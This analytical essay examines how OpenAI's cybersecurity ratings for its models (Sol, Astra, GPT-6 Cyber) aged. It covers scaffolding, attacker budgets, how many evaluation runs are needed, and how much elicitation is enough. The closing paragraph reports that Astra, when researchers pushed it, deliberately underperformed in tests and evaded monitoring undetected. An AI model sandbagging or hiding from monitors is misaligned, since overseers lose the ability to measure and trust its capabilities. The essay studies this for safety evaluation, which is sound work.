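OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in the system card it published on July 9, 2026. By August 7, it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, was Critical. The July rating may have been correct for Sol, but it was out of date within 29 days as a statement about AI models in general.

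Further training is harder to track than a new model. OpenAI recognizes that enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights can make an earlier assessment inapplicable. But it ordinarily assumes that a fine-tuned version of a model below High needs no further safeguards, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. That default is sensible for most fine-tuning but riskier for a model that already builds engine-level primitives, because training on exploit development could teach it the last step.

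OpenAI's security models give one indication of how much specialised training adds. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, GPT-6 Cyber is a variant of Astra for authorised security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym against Astra's 42.4%, and 36.9% against 29.7% on a hardened version. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built on real systems, it solved 90 of 288, fewer than Astra's 96. These differences are modest, but Astra was already very good at this work, so the comparison doesn't show what similar training would do for a model that has never built a general primitive.

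### If the scaffolding is at fault

A judgment that depends on weak scaffolding can stop being valid without any change to the model. Stelling and colleagues give better scaffolding as an example of an outside change that can require new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

The developer of a hosted model can rerun its tests when a better scaffold appears and tighten its safeguards if the result has changed, but it has to notice the scaffold first. OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments, which don't include a scaffold published by outsiders. Only the more general promise to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed" would cover that case.

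A developer that has released a model's weights can't do this, because it can't recall the copies. Before release, it has to allow for future scaffolds, so it needs a margin between the model's measured performance and the threshold.

The size of that margin depends on which stage of exploitation matters. If a developer released the weights of a model that scored just under the developer's limit, a scaffold like the one that roughly doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitGym count would put the model well over it. On EXPLOITBENCH, by contrast, better scaffolding helped GPT-5.5 build engine-level primitives but not escape the sandbox.

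It would therefore be safer to set the warning threshold one stage before the feared outcome than to double the final score. If that outcome is code execution outside the sandbox, a developer could treat reliable engine-level primitives as the warning level for released weights. This would sometimes hold back a model that no scaffold could have taken further, but that seems reasonable because nobody can reverse the release.

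### If the budget is at fault

If an agent fails because it gets too few attempts or tokens, a "below threshold" judgment holds only up to a certain amount of spending. A developer should state that amount and compare it with what an attacker could afford.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of building an exploit on each attempt. An evaluator who makes ten independent attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. The table gives the number of attempts needed for that 95% chance and the approximate cost at three prices from earlier tests. A run of 50 million tokens on AISI's security tasks cost about $10, and an average EXPLOITBENCH run cost $51 with GPT-5.5 and $204 with Mythos.

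| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | At $10 each | At $51 each | At $204 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 | $1,500 | $5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $61,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $30,000 | $153,000 | $611,000 |

At a 1% success rate and $51 per attempt, the first success would take 100 attempts on average and cost $5,100, about half of Google's $10,000 reward for a V8 exploit. Many criminal groups could probably afford that, and a government certainly could. A success rate that looks like failure in an ordinary test may therefore be enough for a real attack.

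Repeated attempts at one bug are useless if the agent has no chance of exploiting it, but an attacker can spread the 300 attempts across different bugs. If the attacker picks the bugs at random and the agent's average chance of exploiting one is 1%, the chance of at least one exploit is about 95%, even if the agent can exploit only a few easy ones. An average score is therefore quite a good guide to whether an agent can exploit at least one of many programs, though a poor guide to whether it can exploit a particular one.

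Evaluators need far more runs than the attacker to rule this out by counting failures. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that an attacker with *m* attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. The chance per attempt, *p*, must then satisfy (1 − *p*)^*m* ≥ 0.95. A series of *n* failures rules out any larger *p* only if 0.95^(*n*/*m*) ≤ 0.05, so

*n* / *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58

The evaluator needs about 58 failures, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker can make. An evaluator who accepts a 50% chance of a successful attack still needs more than four per attempt. If the attacker has 30 attempts, the stricter standard requires about 1,750 runs, or roughly $90,000 at $51 each. GPT-5.5's 123 EXPLOITBENCH runs without code execution are far too few to meet it. The average chance of success could still be 2.4% per run, which would give that attacker about an even chance of succeeding.

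Few developers will pay for thousands of runs on every model, so they need other evidence. The step at which the runs stopped is probably the most useful. An agent that never built a primitive in 123 runs has several steps left and would have to complete them all in one run. An agent that often builds primitives and once took control of the program is much closer, even though neither has finished an exploit. A developer can also test at several budgets and check whether success is still rising at the largest one.

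Any stated spending limit also goes out of date. If the price of a run halves, the same money buys twice as many attempts, so a developer that had found a model safe against an attacker with $10,000 has now shown this only for an attacker with $5,000.

### How much elicitation is enough

However, if evaluators may spend any amount and give any help, they can make almost any model appear to cross a threshold. A team of experts could guide a weak model through each step of an exploit and then credit the model with the result. If almost every model crosses the threshold, evaluators cannot use it to identify which models need stronger safeguards.

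False alarms also do harm. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it kept many research workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work more than it ultimately intended. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, these measures would have hindered researchers and defenders unnecessarily.

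The best answer is to limit elicitation to what a particular attacker could do. OpenAI's reference to the attacker in its threat model suggests this approach, but the company would need to say how much money, time and skill that attacker has. Evaluators could then work within those limits, with a margin for better tools, and exclude hints that supply the missing ability. For a criminal group with $20,000 and one competent programmer, they could justify hundreds of runs and a good public scaffold, but not help from an expert on the Linux kernel's allocator. An assessment of a government attacker should include that help.

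The cost of building an exploit without the model also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent needs $1 million of tokens to build an exploit that a specialist would build for $100,000. The model can do the work but hasn't removed a bottleneck, so it is hard to rate it High on that evidence alone. OpenAI defines the Critical threshold, however, by what the model can do without human help, and mentions no price. A few extremely expensive successes could therefore be better evidence for Critical than for High, which seems wrong because Critical is the higher threshold. A stated budget for each threshold would fix this.

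Nobody has settled how large those budgets should be. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers. They say current methods can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability in a model with safeguards, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Inability cases have the same gap. An evaluator can report that an exploit takes 300 attempts and $15,000, but somebody still has to decide whether that is difficult enough.

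### OpenAI's decisions before Astra

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had reason to expect rapid change. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on security contest challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution.

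Under a precautionary rating, the developer applies the safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, so a poor test result alone doesn't exempt the model. This makes sense if elicitation gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. But it also means a High rating doesn't by itself show that anyone saw the model do what the threshold describes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol at High, a July decision that relied on what Sol failed to do. OpenAI explains that Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself in testing. The strength of this argument from inability depends on how hard the testers tried to get Sol to succeed. For example, in OpenAI's later tests on recent V8 bugs, Sol's success rate roughly doubled when fewer runs hit a limit. Even the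 higher rate is for known bugs in one program, so it doesn't show that the July rating was wrong.

The Critical threshold also doesn't cover what the model can do with a skilled person's help. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find two unknown flaws in V8. An attacker could have chained them to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. OpenAI still rated the model High, which is consistent with the threshold's wording because people were involved. A rating below Critical is therefore a poor guide to what an expert attacker could achieve with the same model.

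### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It refers to internal tests over the previous few days and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

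OpenAI therefore acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical more than three weeks before declaring it so. This was probably the right order, because if the company had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks developing a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls. On August 18 it also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

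On September 1 OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and this time it relied on successes. Besides the perfect EXPLOITBENCH score, the company reported results that go beyond known bugs:

- During the test on 20 recent V8 bugs, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit.
- In an expert-led assessment of a hardened browser, it built a complete chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.
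- In a hardened operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results are much closer to the Critical threshold than any benchmark score, because Astra had to find the bugs as well as exploit them. Astra failed to achieve code execution in 61% of its attempts on the 20 recent bugs, but those failures matter little for the threshold because it also produced a working exploit chain against a hardened browser.

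OpenAI discloses little about the effort involved. The September 1 announcement compares Astra's token use with Sol's, but its text gives no number of attempts, token limit or cost for any result. It also doesn't name the browser or operating system in the expert-led assessments, or explain how much the experts directed the model. The formal threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary says Astra works without a person "guiding each step". A model could meet the looser description even if a person chose the target and corrected its course several times.

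The missing figures matter less for a success than they would for a failure, since the exploits exist whatever they cost. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether a similar chain would cost an attacker $100 or $100,000, so they can't estimate how many attacks to expect.

Some outside evidence suggests that Astra was a large step up. Irregular, a security company that also worked with AISI on the budget tests, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

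### After Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical cybersecurity rating when it released the model to selected customers on November 5, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Six months earlier, the best agent on ExploitGym had exploited 22 of 193 kernel bugs. The two results aren't comparable, because OpenAI's researchers worked with the model and chose their own bugs, but it is now very hard to argue that models in general can't do this work.

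Benchmark scores alone don't explain where OpenAI sets the threshold between High and Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym. Astra, which is rated Critical, scored 42.4%. A ten-point difference on known bugs doesn't indicate a new kind of danger, so the rating must depend mainly on the expert-led assessments.

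Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-6 Cyber couldn't beat FrontierCyber's fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. OpenAI had cited similar failures as evidence that Sol was below Critical, but it did not rate GPT-6 Cyber below Critical. The two decisions are compatible if "many hardened systems" means many well-defended systems rather than the best-defended ones. But that reading lets the company decide what counts as "hardened", so a developer that wanted a lower rating could get one by choosing harder targets.

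A future model's failure to build an exploit may also be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when the company's researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI did not report that it had held back in ordinary tests. The finding doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit by trying less hard, but it does weaken any later argument that a similar model is below a threshold because it failed and its written reasoning looked honest. OpenAI lists two potential responses for models that might underperform on purpose: finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.
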